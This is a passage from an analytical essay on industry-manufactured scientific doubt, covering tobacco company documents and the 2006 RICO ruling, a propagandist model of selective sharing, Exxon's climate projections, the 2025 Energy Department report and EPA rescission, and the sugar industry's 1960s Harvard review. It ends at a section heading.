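The archive record clearly indicates that Brown & Williamson produced the paper, though secondary accounts disagree about which company did. The paper is in that company's collection, and SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* gives its page numbers in the litigation files as 690010951 to 690010959. The next page, 690010960, begins a memo in which John Burgard, the company's executive vice president for sales and public relations, ordered the project. SourceWatch names Robert Pittman, a brand marketing supervisor, as the individual author, but calls this an educated guess.

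The proposal was a marketing plan to add text about smoking and health to cigarette advertisements. The company then drafted such advertisements for its Kool brand and tested them on focus groups.

The surrounding papers complicate the usual reading of the line about doubt as a confession. The proposal says that a controversy would be a chance to put across "the real facts about smoking and health". A list of objectives filed a few pages later calls the belief that smoking causes lung cancer a "false conviction" and describes criticism of the cigarette as slander. The marketing staff may have believed this, or they may have been writing what their managers liked to read. Either way, the proposal is strong evidence that they intended to create a controversy, but only weak evidence that they knew the charge against cigarettes was true.

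Documents from senior company figures are better evidence of what the industry knew. In July 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote an internal memo on the coming Surgeon General's report and the damage it might do. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats the memo as critically important because it indicates that top executives knew about the dangers of smoking in the early 1960s. In 1980 the firm's parent, British-American Tobacco, considered breaking with the rest of the industry and admitting that smoking causes cancer, according to company papers that The Spokesman-Review described. This suggests that its directors believed smoking causes cancer.

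On 1 May 1972, eight years after the Surgeon General's verdict, Fred Panzer described the strategy plainly to the president of the Tobacco Institute, the companies' trade association, where he was a public relations specialist. He wrote that the industry had defended itself for nearly twenty years with a single "holding strategy", which consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and encouraging scientific research as the only way to resolve the question. SourceWatch reproduces the passage.

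The Institute also tried to measure its effect on the public. In 1967 the companies' chief executives approved a plan that included opinion surveys before and after a round of messages on smoking and health, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Tobacco Industry Project List* (2015). The television networks apparently refused to air the spots.

### What the court found

In September 1999 the US government sued the major cigarette manufacturers and two of their associations under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law better known for its use against organised crime. The government had to prove that the defendants schemed to defraud the public and used mailings or wire transmissions to further the scheme. Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, heard the case without a jury and ruled on 17 August 2006. She dated the conspiracy to the Plaza Hotel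 meeting (CNNMoney, 2006).

Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that the companies had falsely denied, distorted and minimised the harm from smoking for decades. Before 1964, she found, the evidence was growing but scientists had not reached a consensus. Even so, the companies acknowledged the link between smoking and disease in their own documents while denying it in a joint campaign that began in the 1950s. The Surgeon General's 1964 report represented a consensus that smoking causes disease. Kessler found fraud in "most, but not all" of the areas in which the government had alleged it.

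Kessler accepted that there was no scientific consensus in the early years, but still found that the companies had deceived people. Her finding answers their best defence, which is that the science really was unsettled when they called it unsettled. A company can correctly report that experts disagree and still mislead readers who trust it by hiding what its own staff have concluded. American fraud law covers such half-truths if the speaker intends them to mislead.

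Kessler also concluded, in a finding quoted by the law blog Blackstone Today (2009), that the companies had acted to protect themselves from legal claims over smoking and health. She found that executives and lawyers had directed some of the industry's joint research, including "special projects" at the Council for Tobacco Research, which is hard to reconcile with the Frank Statement's promise of disinterested scientific advice. The Los Angeles Times article *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* quotes her as writing that lawyers had played "an absolutely central role" in the whole enterprise. An earlier study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), used leaked and confidential company papers to examine how lawyers helped select the research.

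The companies appealed. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit upheld the manufacturers' liability but dismissed the two trade bodies from the suit because they had already dissolved. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

The appeal judges also explained that cases like this are hard to prove because direct evidence of a person's state of mind is rare. Courts usually infer an intent to defraud from the circumstances. For a corporation, they look at the employees who made, ordered or approved the misleading statement. If the company's own research repeatedly pointed to some fact, this can be evidence that the officials who denied it meant to deceive. Tobacco is the clearest case of manufactured doubt because outsiders can read what the general counsel and the public relations staff wrote to one another. In most disputes over dissent, they have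 only the public statements and the funding, and have to guess at the rest.

The tobacco case is also unusual because so much of the evidence came out through lawsuits and leaks. Merrell Williams stole the Yeaman memo while working for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson. Other evidence may have been lost. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, Kessler found in 2004 that eleven senior Philip Morris executives had violated her order to preserve documents. She fined the company $2.75 million and barred the eleven from testifying. If no such internal documents have surfaced in another dispute, it may be because none exist, or only because nobody has sued to obtain them.

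The companies have since changed their argument. According to Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), Proctor, the historian of ignorance, told a symposium that their lawyers now answer sick smokers' lawsuits by claiming that "everyone knew but no one had proof". The two parts of this claim don't strictly contradict each other, since people can believe something before scientists establish it. But a company that spent decades trying to persuade smokers that the danger was doubtful is badly placed to blame them for not acting on it.

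### A model of selective sharing

Proving that the companies meant to create doubt does not prove that they succeeded. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that the campaign's effect is difficult to separate from other influences. Smoking was part of everyday life, including for doctors and legislators, and the industry gave politicians a great deal of money. Policy might have changed slowly without any campaign. They therefore built a computer model in which they could add a propagandist, or take one away, and leave everything else alone. It works like this:

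1. Scientists choose between two actions. Action A is well understood and succeeds half the time. Action B is new and actually succeeds slightly more often, say 55 per cent of the time, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 55 or 45 per cent.
2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times. Those who favour A use A and learn nothing new about B.
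3. Scientists share their results with colleagues, either with two neighbours in a ring or with everybody. They then revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
4. Policy makers run no experiments. They start out sceptical of B, and they update in the same way on the results of whichever scientists they listen to.
5. The propagandist sees every scientist's results, picks out the ones in which B did badly, and passes only those to the policy makers.

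In the tobacco dispute, the belief that B is better corresponds to the conclusion the companies disliked. The propagandist never invents or alters a result.

Real results can mislead. Suppose ten scientists each try B on ten patients, and it succeeds in 7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 3 of them, for a total of 55 successes and 45 failures. A policy maker starts out 25 per cent confident that B is better, which is odds of 1 to 3. B's success rate is 55 per cent if it is better and 45 per cent if it is not, so each success multiplies those odds by 55/45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number. Only the difference between the number of successes and the number of failures therefore matters. The propagandist forwards the two worst studies, which contain 7 successes and 13 failures.

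| What the policy maker sees | Successes minus failures | Confidence that B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 25% |
| All ten studies | +10 | 71% |
| Two studies with 6 successes each | +4 | 43% |
| Those two, plus the propagandist's two | −2 | 18% |
| All ten, plus the propagandist's two again | +4 | 43% |

The policy maker who listens to only two scientists ends the round more sceptical than before, although the evidence as a whole favours B. A policy maker who hears from all ten still moves towards the truth, but less far. The last row counts the two bad studies twice. Weatherall and colleagues allow this deliberately because repetition affects people. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the pattern stayed much the same.

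Over many rounds this becomes a tug of war. If *B* is the policy maker's confidence in round *t*, then on average:

*B*(*t* + 1) = *Y*<sub>P</sub> × *Y*<sub>S</sub> × *B*(*t*)

*Y*<sub>S</sub>, the scientists' effect, is always greater than 1, and *Y*<sub>P</sub>, the propagandist's effect, is always less than 1. Confidence falls when their product is below 1. In many of the simulations, all the scientists became more than 99 per cent confident in B while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite.

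Policy makers were harder to mislead when they listened to more scientists and when B was much better than A. If the scientific community grew but policy makers still listened to the same number of scientists, the propagandist often just had more misleading results to pass on. Slow debate could also hurt. The philosopher Kevin Zollman had shown that scientists are often more likely to reach the truth if they take longer to agree, because they don't settle too early on a mistake. But when the propagandist influences public belief more than the scientists do, each extra round of debate does further damage to it.

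Small studies help the propagandist because they are more likely to mislead by chance. Suppose there is enough money to try B on 1,000 patients, and B succeeds 55 per cent of the time. The table shows what to expect if scientists divide those patients into studies of different sizes. A study is misleading if B succeeds in fewer than half of its patients.

| Patients in each study | Number of studies | Chance that a study misleads | Misleading studies to expect |
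|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 45% | 450 |
| 10 | 100 | 26% | 26 |
| 100 | 10 | 13% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.07% | Almost none |

The total evidence is the same in every row. Someone who reads all of it will reach about the same conclusion however the scientists divided it up, but someone who sees only the misleading studies won't.

Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a propagandist who pays for original research, does it properly and publishes only the results that favour A. The propagandist again did best by running the smallest studies possible. Neither this strategy nor sharing other people's results required outright fraud, but sharing was often the better strategy, especially when the scientific community was large and the problem hard. Sharing costs less, and nobody can dismiss the studies as industry work.

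In another version, they replaced the propagandist with a well-meaning journalist who reported one result on each side in every round. Policy makers who relied on this journalist still moved towards the truth, because the results for B were stronger on average, but much more slowly than those who saw all the results.

### What the model can show

A model of this kind can show that a mechanism works in principle, but Weatherall and colleagues say that modelling alone cannot establish that selective sharing delayed action on tobacco. They argue that the model and the historical record together give strong reasons to think selective sharing was an important cause of the delay. The record shows that the companies did something like what the propagandist does in the model, where this can be enough to mislead people who update sensibly on everything they see.

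These policy makers are rather trusting, though, because they treat the propagandist's studies as a fair sample. A policy maker who knew that somebody was forwarding only the failures would expect a few failures whichever action was better, and would learn little from them. The paper suggests adjusting for filtered evidence as a possible defence but leaves this to later work. Real policy makers are probably somewhere in between, since they often know that an industry is lobbying them but not which studies it has left out.

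The model also fits the lung cancer dispute less well than the name of the method it describes, the Tobacco Strategy, suggests. Selective sharing works best when both the effect and the studies are small. Smoking had a large effect on lung cancer and the cohort studies were large, so the companies had few contrary surveys to share. They relied more on citing eminent doubters, anomalies, and other causes such as asbestos. Fisher's objection was about a confounder, and the model has no confounders. Its scientists run clean experiments, so enough data always settles the question. The model applies better to disputes in which the suspected harm is modest and the studies really do conflict.

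### Stricter proof by machine

Research on everyday pollution often fits that description. Many such studies report relative risks well below two, where Hill thought a critic could most plausibly blame some other habit. In 2025 the press reported on an AI tool for reviewing studies of this kind. The risk analyst Louis Anthony (Tony) Cox had developed it with money from the American Chemistry Council, which represents US chemical manufacturers. Cox disclosed the funding, which his consultancy received in 2022 and 2023.

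Cox proposed using language models such as ChatGPT to help authors examine and revise causal claims in papers on the possible health effects of exposures (*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Technologies to Develop a "Causal Research Assistant"*). The American Chemistry Council says the method separates verifiable observations from modelling assumptions, judgements and preconceptions that the data do not imply. Cox (2025) describes an experimental successor, AIA2, meant to weigh conflicting causal claims across several papers (*An AI assistant for critically assessing and synthesizing clusters of journal articles*).

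In *An AI assistant to help review and improve causal reasoning*, Cox (2024) defends the project as a way to improve science. He argues that authors and reviewers often find it hard to draw sound causal conclusions from observational data, and presents the assistant as a source of structured advice. Cox describes a real problem. Epidemiologists sometimes write "causes" when they have shown only an association, and a tool that caught the mistake would be useful whoever had paid for it.

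The worry is how people would use the objections. A reviewer can nearly always find an untested assumption in an observational study, and software can do so for thousands of papers with very little effort. If regulators treated every such assumption as a reason to wait, the chemical makers would gain from the delay even if each criticism were correct. The regulators would be confusing whether a finding is established with whether the evidence is enough to act on.

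The funding is a reason to check the tool carefully, but it does not show that Cox or the council privately accepts the findings the tool will criticise. The case against the cigarette companies rested on evidence of such private acceptance. Because AIA2 is freely available, critics can test it without knowing anybody's motives. They could give it equally weak studies, some reporting harm and some reporting none, and check whether it criticises both kinds equally often. A study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one, and an even-handed reviewer would point that out as readily as a possible confounder.

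## Climate change: company science and public doubt

The causal finding in the climate dispute is that greenhouse gases released by people, chiefly carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas, have caused almost all the warming since the late nineteenth century. Nobody can test this with a randomised trial, because there is only one Earth. Climate scientists instead had to check for other possible explanations, as Cornfield and his colleagues did for smoking.

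### How scientists traced the warming to people

Sunlight warms the ground, which gives off heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of this radiation and sends part of it back down. John Tyndall demonstrated the absorption in his laboratory in 1859, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated how much a change in the gas would alter the temperature. If the concentration rises from *C*<sub>0</sub> to *C*, the extra heating in watts per square metre is roughly:

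5.35 × ln(*C* / *C*<sub>0</sub>)

The relationship is logarithmic, so each doubling of the carbon dioxide concentration adds the same amount of heating, about 3.7 watts per square metre. The concentration rose from about 280 parts per million (ppm) before industrialisation to about 420 in 2023, which gives 5.35 × ln(1.5), or about 2.2 watts of extra heating per square metre of the planet.

The obvious possible confounders were the sun, volcanoes, and natural swings in the oceans and atmosphere. A brighter sun would warm both the lower and upper atmosphere, whereas carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere but cools the stratosphere above it. Balloons and satellites have recorded the pattern expected from carbon dioxide. Researchers also run climate models with and without human emissions, and only the runs with emissions reproduce the observed warming.

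The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, reported in 1995 that it had detected a human effect on global temperature. In 2021, in its sixth and latest assessment, it wrote: "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land." Its best estimate was that people had caused 1.07°C of warming between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, almost exactly the amount observed. It put the combined contribution of the sun and volcanoes at between −0.1 and +0.1°C.

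In 2004 Naomi Oreskes tried to measure how widely scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change by reading the abstracts of 928 papers, published between 1993 and 2003, that a database listed under "global climate change". Three quarters accepted the human cause explicitly or implicitly, a quarter dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position, and none rejected it. In 2021 Mark Lynas and two colleagues drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 climate papers published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical.

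Critics object that such counts treat silence as agreement. John Cook and colleagues arrived at their famous 2013 figure of 97 per cent after excluding the two thirds of their 11,944 abstracts that took no position. The objection is reasonable, though authors rarely restate what their readers already accept. Surveys of scientists avoid the problem. In one led by Krista Myers in 2021, 98.7 per cent of 153 confirmed climate experts attributed the warming mostly to human activity. All these figures measure agreement about the cause of the warming, not about how harmful it will be or what anyone should do.

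Agreement is more convincing when it includes researchers with different employers, as Miller argued. The agreement on climate change included scientists who worked for an oil company.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

Journalists discovered in 2015 that Exxon's scientists had been warning its managers about global warming since 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked how accurate those scientists' projections had been. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications for temperature forecasts and found 16, in documents dated 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models for 12 of these, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

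A forecast can fail because the physics was wrong, or because the forecaster misjudged how much carbon dioxide people would emit. Supran and colleagues therefore compared the projections with later observations in two ways, first by warming per decade and then by warming relative to the change in heating from greenhouse gases. They called a projection consistent if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between forecast and observation included zero. Because some graphs and tables contained several scenarios, they also repeated both tests counting each graph or table once.

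| Consistent with later observations | Warming per decade | Warming relative to extra heating |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 projections | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| The 12 separate graphs and tables | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |

A vague forecast passes this kind of test more easily than a precise one, so the "skill score" in the same study is more informative. It compares a projection's errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100 per cent, and one that does worse than the no-warming forecast scores below zero. The 16 projections averaged 67 per cent on warming over time, and the company's own models averaged 72. For comparison, 18 academic and government projections averaged 69. The earliest Exxon projection, from 1977, predicted far too much warming and scored −22.

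Exxon's scientists forecast an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in the academic and government models. They also estimated that the human effect on the climate would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In the 1970s, they agreed with the majority of researchers, who expected warming rather than an ice age.

The company's public statements differed from its internal projections. A 1988 internal memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, denied that anyone had "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". His successor, Rex Tillerson, claimed in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 ppm of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were not good enough. Exxon's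 1982 projection implied 1.3°C more warming at 600 ppm than at 450. Since warming rises roughly with the logarithm of carbon dioxide concentration, this is equivalent to about 3°C for each doubling, which is also the IPCC's current best estimate of the eventual warming.

Supran and colleagues add that the company's scientists reported about as much uncertainty as academics did (±21 per cent, compared with ±16 per cent). This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the figures describe how precisely the average of many projections is known, and a manager reading a single forecast faced a wider range. But the company's executives suggested that human-caused warming might not happen, which its scientists never did.

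### The company's reply

ExxonMobil responded in January 2023 that people who say "Exxon knew" had reached the wrong conclusions. It cited a 2019 ruling by New York judge Barry Ostrager, who rejected the state's claim that the company had misled investors about the likely costs of climate regulation. Ostrager stressed that he was deciding a securities case, not a climate case, so his ruling doesn't settle whether the company misled the public about the science. ExxonMobil had also objected that an earlier study by Supran and Oreskes grouped Exxon and Mobil together, although they were separate companies until 1999. The objection is relevant only to statements made before the merger, when Mobil's advertisements aren't evidence that Exxon contradicted its own scientists.

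Exxon could argue more convincingly that it hardly kept its science secret, since five of the 12 documents containing projections were peer-reviewed papers that anybody could read. It could add that even an accurate forecast was still only a forecast in 1982. Supran and colleagues judged it against temperatures up to 2019, which nobody at Exxon had at the time.

This is a decent defence of what the company said in the 1980s, when outside scientists were unsure too. It is much weaker for statements made after 1995, when the IPCC announced the detection that Exxon's scientists had predicted, and it can't excuse Tillerson's remarks two decades later. Publishing in journals doesn't excuse them either, because shareholders and newspaper readers seldom see technical papers, and Kessler found the cigarette companies liable for what they had told the public.

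Supran and Oreskes, who wrote the study with a third researcher, have given expert help to plaintiffs suing oil companies and have supported the campaign for investors to sell fossil fuel shares. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the work, according to the study's library record. Readers have good reason to check the calculations, and can do so because the documents and temperature records are public.

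No court has yet found that the oil companies deceived the public, as Kessler found that the tobacco companies had. Jones (2026), in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, reports that the US Supreme Court heard a case on 5 October 2026 in which Boulder, Colorado, seeks compensation from Suncor and ExxonMobil. The justices are considering whether they can hear the appeal yet and whether federal law blocks the claim, and they can answer both questions without deciding whether the companies deceived anyone.

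### A booklet from 1980

Historians usually date organised disinformation about climate to 1989, but Franta, in *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming* (2021), dates it to August 1980. That month the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, published the policy booklet *Two Energy Futures*. The API acknowledged that "some scientists believe" carbon dioxide could raise temperatures worldwide, but wrote that others were "more sanguine". It named the astronomer Carl Sagan as someone who saw a cooling effect counteracting the greenhouse effect.

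Sagan and two colleagues had been less reassuring. They argued that people had cooled the planet by about 1°C over thousands of years by turning forest into desert, since bare land reflects more sunlight. Another degree of cooling by 2100 would require stripping nearly all the Earth's land bare, and would offset only part of the warming from fossil fuels. In *Cosmos*, published the same year, Sagan warned that a rise of one or two degrees could be catastrophic.

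This error may have been careless, since the API cited a magazine's summary of Sagan's article and the booklet's writer may never have read the original. Carelessness is a less convincing explanation for what the API left out. In February 1980 John Laurmann, a Stanford engineer, had briefed its climate task force on the likely results of continued growth in fossil fuel use. He expected 1°C of warming by 2005, which would be barely noticeable, 2.5°C by 2038, with major economic consequences, and 5°C by 2067, with "globally catastrophic effects". His later dates now look too early. Six months after the briefing, the API recommended a large expansion of coal and synthetic fuels and assured readers that it would not significantly damage the environment.

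The people who wrote the booklet may not have known what the task force had heard, because large organisations often fail to pass information on. Even so, the API as an institution had received a serious warning and told the public something more comforting. Franta discloses that he has worked as a consultant in climate lawsuits. Readers can easily check his account of Sagan's views against Sagan's article.

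### The attacks on Mann, Bradley and Hughes

Public doubt can also affect the scientists who do the research. In 1998 and 1999 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes used tree rings, corals and ice cores to reconstruct up to a thousand years of Northern Hemisphere temperatures. Their graph, nearly flat for centuries before rising steeply, became known as the hockey stick, and the IPCC displayed it prominently in 2001. ExxonMobil complained in a press release that year: "The error bars are huge, yet some prefer to ignore them." The three scientists had drawn the error bars on the graph and included the words "uncertainties, and limitations" in the title of their 1999 paper.

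Some of the criticism was useful. Stephen McIntyre, who had worked in mining, and the economist Ross McKitrick showed that one step in the statistical method tended to produce hockey-stick shapes even from random data. A panel of the US National Research Council agreed in 2006 that researchers should avoid this step, but found that it had made little difference to the result. The panel had high confidence in the reconstruction for the last 400 years and less for earlier centuries.

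Other attacks took the form of official demands for records. In 2005 Joe Barton, a Republican congressman from Texas who chaired the House energy committee, demanded data, computer code and funding records from all three men, covering their whole careers. In 2010 Virginia's attorney general demanded years of Mann's correspondence from his former university, and the state's Supreme Court stopped him in 2012. Mann also received death threats.

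Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, argue that some dissent actively impedes science and that climate research is rife with it. They say such dissent takes up scientists' time with objections that teach them nothing, and makes some scientists afraid to work on certain topics or to defend their conclusions as firmly as they think the evidence warrants. The lost time is easy to document. The fear is harder to measure because research that scientists avoid leaves little trace, though Mann himself kept publishing and became more outspoken.

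Biddle and Leuschner propose general conditions, based on inductive risk, under which dissent is harmful. Any such test is awkward to apply to people in the hockey stick dispute, because the same critics may make a sound point about statistics and also give a politician arguments to use.

### Three groups under one label

Campaigners often call everyone who disputes some part of the climate consensus a "denier". This groups together people who have different motives and dispute different claims.

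Some of those who disputed climate science were paid to campaign. In 1998 an American Petroleum Institute working group drafted a communications plan that defined "victory" as the point when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science. Like the cigarette company's memo about doubt, the plan is strong evidence that the group intended to create doubt, but weaker evidence of what its members believed.

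Others, such as the physicists of the Marshall Institute, objected for political reasons. They feared regulation and seem to have been sincere. Exposing their funding would not address their objections, and it would be better to ask for new data.

Other researchers accept the human cause but disagree about quantities. The most important is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 1979 an American panel estimated it at between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and the range barely changed for forty years. The IPCC now considers 2.5 to 4°C likely. Nicholas Lewis and Judith Curry have published estimates near 1.5°C, while James Hansen, the former NASA scientist who warned Congress about warming in 1988, has argued for 4.8°C.

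| Climate sensitivity | Eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone at 420 ppm | At 560 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.9°C | 1.5°C |
| 3°C | 1.8°C | 3°C |
| 4.8°C | 2.8°C | 4.8°C |

In all three rows, carbon dioxide warms the planet. Someone who accepts the first row can reasonably support a weaker policy than someone who accepts the third, and neither rejects that finding. Hansen is about as far from the IPCC's best estimate as Lewis and Curry are, but people don't generally call him a denier. This suggests that people apply the label partly based on which policy a dissenter's estimate would justify.

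A person can also belong to more than one group, or be useful to a group they don't belong to. In 2025, Curry and McKitrick co-wrote a report for the American government.

### The Energy Department's report

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles. It also gave opponents of those limits a strong reason to attack the science. Wynne had observed a similar effect with policies that rest on science alone.

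On 29 July 2025 the EPA proposed to rescind the finding. The same day, the Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, by Curry, McKitrick, John Christy, Steven Koonin and Roy Spencer. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen all five. On its web page about the report, the department calls them independent scientists with diverse expertise.

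The five did not deny that carbon dioxide causes warming. According to the department's summary, they concluded that the warming appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, that aggressive measures against it could do more harm than good, and that American policy would have "undetectably small" direct effects on the global climate. They found that US historical data do not support claims that hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts had become more frequent or intense. DieselNet's *US DOE releases critical review of GHG emission impact on US climate* reports that they also suggested scientists might be underestimating the sun's part in late twentieth-century warming.

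Some of these claims depart further from mainstream science than others. The IPCC itself has little confidence in long-term trends in tornadoes. However, it is virtually certain that extreme heat has become more common in most regions, and the department's list does not include heat. The suggestion about the sun concerns the cause of the warming, where the evidence is strongest.

More than 85 scientists responded in a 459-page document, calling the report biased, full of errors and unfit to guide policy. Benjamin Santer complained that the five had contradicted his findings on the cooling stratosphere while citing his work. The case resembles the API's use of Sagan. The department's own scientists criticised the report too, according to E&E News' *Trump sidelines climate contrarians in science rollback*. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded in a separate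 assessment, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025), that the evidence linking emissions to public harm had grown stronger since 2009, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*.

Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued over how the department had set up the group. American law requires federal advisory committees to meet in public and keep open records. The department replied that the five had only exchanged facts with an official, and that the case was moot because it had disbanded them. Judge William Young disagreed on 30 January 2026. Records released on his orders indicate at least 18 secret meetings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). According to Volcovici's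 *U.S. federal court says Energy Department climate group violated law*, the department's spokesman responded that the plaintiffs wanted to silence scientists for pointing out that climate science is "far from settled". Young had ruled on the procedure, and a report written in secret can still be correct, but the secrecy kept critics from catching mistakes before the EPA used the work.

### From scientific doubt to legal grounds

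The EPA used the report at first. Its July proposal included, as one of several alternative grounds, the argument that the scientific evidence was inadequate, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that this argument relied heavily on a draft by the five. The agency then dropped the argument. In a footnote to its final rule of 12 February, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the EPA cites concerns that commenters had raised and disclaims reliance on the report "for any aspect of this final action".

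The EPA instead argued that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure, and that Congress never clearly gave the agency power over so large a question. It also argued that the vehicle standards were futile. It calculated that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would lower the global temperature in 2100 by only 0.037°C, and that the standards would achieve about half that. For comparison, it put the variability in measured global temperature between 2016 and 2025 at 0.14°C.

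To reach these numbers, the EPA assumed for the sake of argument that standard climate models were valid. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) point out in *Eliminating the Foundation* that the rule therefore still depends on a scientific conclusion, that the emissions are too small to matter. The five had also called the effect of American policy undetectably small, but the EPA did its own modelling, so the resemblance doesn't prove that it quietly relied on them.

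The arithmetic can be right without showing that regulation is futile, because an effect too small to detect in the global average may do real damage when it reaches everybody. In 2009 the EPA put American vehicles at 4.3 per cent of global emissions. If the world's emissions were divided into 23 sources of about that size, the owner of each could call regulating it futile. The EPA answers that the Act concerns American vehicles, and that trillions of dollars are too much to pay for so small an effect. This dispute is about law and costs, and people can take either side while accepting everything the IPCC wrote about the cause.

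States, cities, and health and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in court. The litigation was still pending on 19 November 2026, according to Jones.

### When a government commissions the dissent

Cigarette companies spread doubt to stop governments from acting. In 2025 the government itself sponsored the doubters. It could repeal its own rules but needed reasons that would survive in court. Although this was not delay, the aim of preventing regulation was similar. An accusation of manufactured doubt still requires proof that the science was well supported and that somebody commissioned the doubt for a purpose other than understanding.

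The first proof is strong on the cause of warming and on harm in general, but weaker on tornadoes and economic cost. For the second, the choice of authors is better evidence than their motives. They had held their views publicly for years, so there is no need to suppose that anyone paid them to change their minds. But even if one in ten qualified researchers shared their outlook, the chance that five picked at random would all share it is 1 in 100,000. Weatherall and colleagues modelled a propagandist who selects studies, and an official can get much the same result by selecting experts, each of whom writes sincerely.

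Choosing dissenters can be legitimate. Koonin had proposed in 2017 that the government appoint a "red team" to attack the consensus and a "blue team" to defend it. Such an exercise might find real errors, and would be hard to call manufactured doubt if both teams worked in the open and officials waited for the outcome. Wright appointed only a red team, and it worked in secret.

The order of events also counts against the government. President Trump asked for recommendations on the endangerment finding on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. On 19 February the EPA's administrator recommended reconsidering it, and on 12 March he announced the reconsideration. The five dated their first draft 27 May. These dates show that the scientific review did not prompt the repeal, but they don't prove bad faith, since an official may sincerely believe a rule is unlawful and also ask for a scientific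 review.

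## Sugar, fat and exercise: accurate research that misleads

Historians broadly agree that cigarette companies manufactured doubt about smoking. They disagree about the sugar industry, which in 1965 paid three Harvard nutrition scientists to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. The scientists were respected and their conclusion was close to what most experts already believed, so if the industry misled people, it did not need anyone to lie.

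### The Harvard review

Heart disease was the leading cause of death in the United States in the 1950s, and many researchers suspected diet. Most blamed saturated fat, which is plentiful in butter and beef and raises blood cholesterol. A smaller group, most famously the British nutritionist John Yudkin, blamed sugar.

*Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) reconstructs the industry's part in this argument from internal papers of the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body. In 1954 the foundation's president calculated that Americans would eat over a third more sugar if they switched to low-fat diets, so the industry had a reason to favour the theory about fat. The foundation paid $6,500 (about $50,000 in 2016 dollars) for the review, its first project on heart disease. Its staff set the objective, supplied articles for the scientists to cover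 and saw drafts.

Robert McGandy, Mark Hegsted and Fredrick Stare published the review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967. They found fault with the studies that implicated sugar and concluded that the only dietary change needed to prevent heart disease was to eat less cholesterol and replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat. They did not mention the foundation's money or role.

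Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz inferred that the industry had sponsored a research programme in the 1960s and 1970s that successfully cast doubt on the dangers of sugar and promoted fat as the culprit. In their university's press release, UCSF's *Sugar Papers Reveal Industry Role in Shifting National Heart Disease Focus* (2016), Kearns added that the review had helped to shape public as well as scientific opinion.

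### The historians' reply

Johns and Oppenheimer (2018), in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?*, answered that these claims stretched the comparison with tobacco too far and judged people of the 1960s by later standards. Their main argument is that Hegsted and his colleagues had just finished a feeding study, in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect, when the foundation approached them. The dairy industry had paid for that study and was dismayed by the result, according to CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018). The sugar industry heard about the findings and then offered money for a review. On this account, the scientists already held the view the foundation paid them to write up, and had published it against an earlier sponsor's interests.

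The opinion was not unusual either. The American Heart Association had already advised people to limit saturated fat, and the theory about sugar had much less evidence and fewer expert supporters. At the time, journals did not require authors to disclose such funding.

Industries with the opposite interest also paid scientists. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025), in *Industrial Distraction*, report that the British Egg Marketing Board and the American National Dairy Council funded research on sugar and heart disease. But CUNY SPH records that the Dairy Council also funded key studies behind the theory about fat, so its funding did not reliably produce the results it wanted. Yudkin thanked food and drug companies in his book *Pure, White and Deadly* for their generous support, and the egg industry paid for his speaking tour, according to *Attempts by Big Sugar to Manipulate the Science*. Anyone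 who dismisses Hegsted because of his sugar industry funding would have to dismiss Yudkin as well.

### Which claims survive

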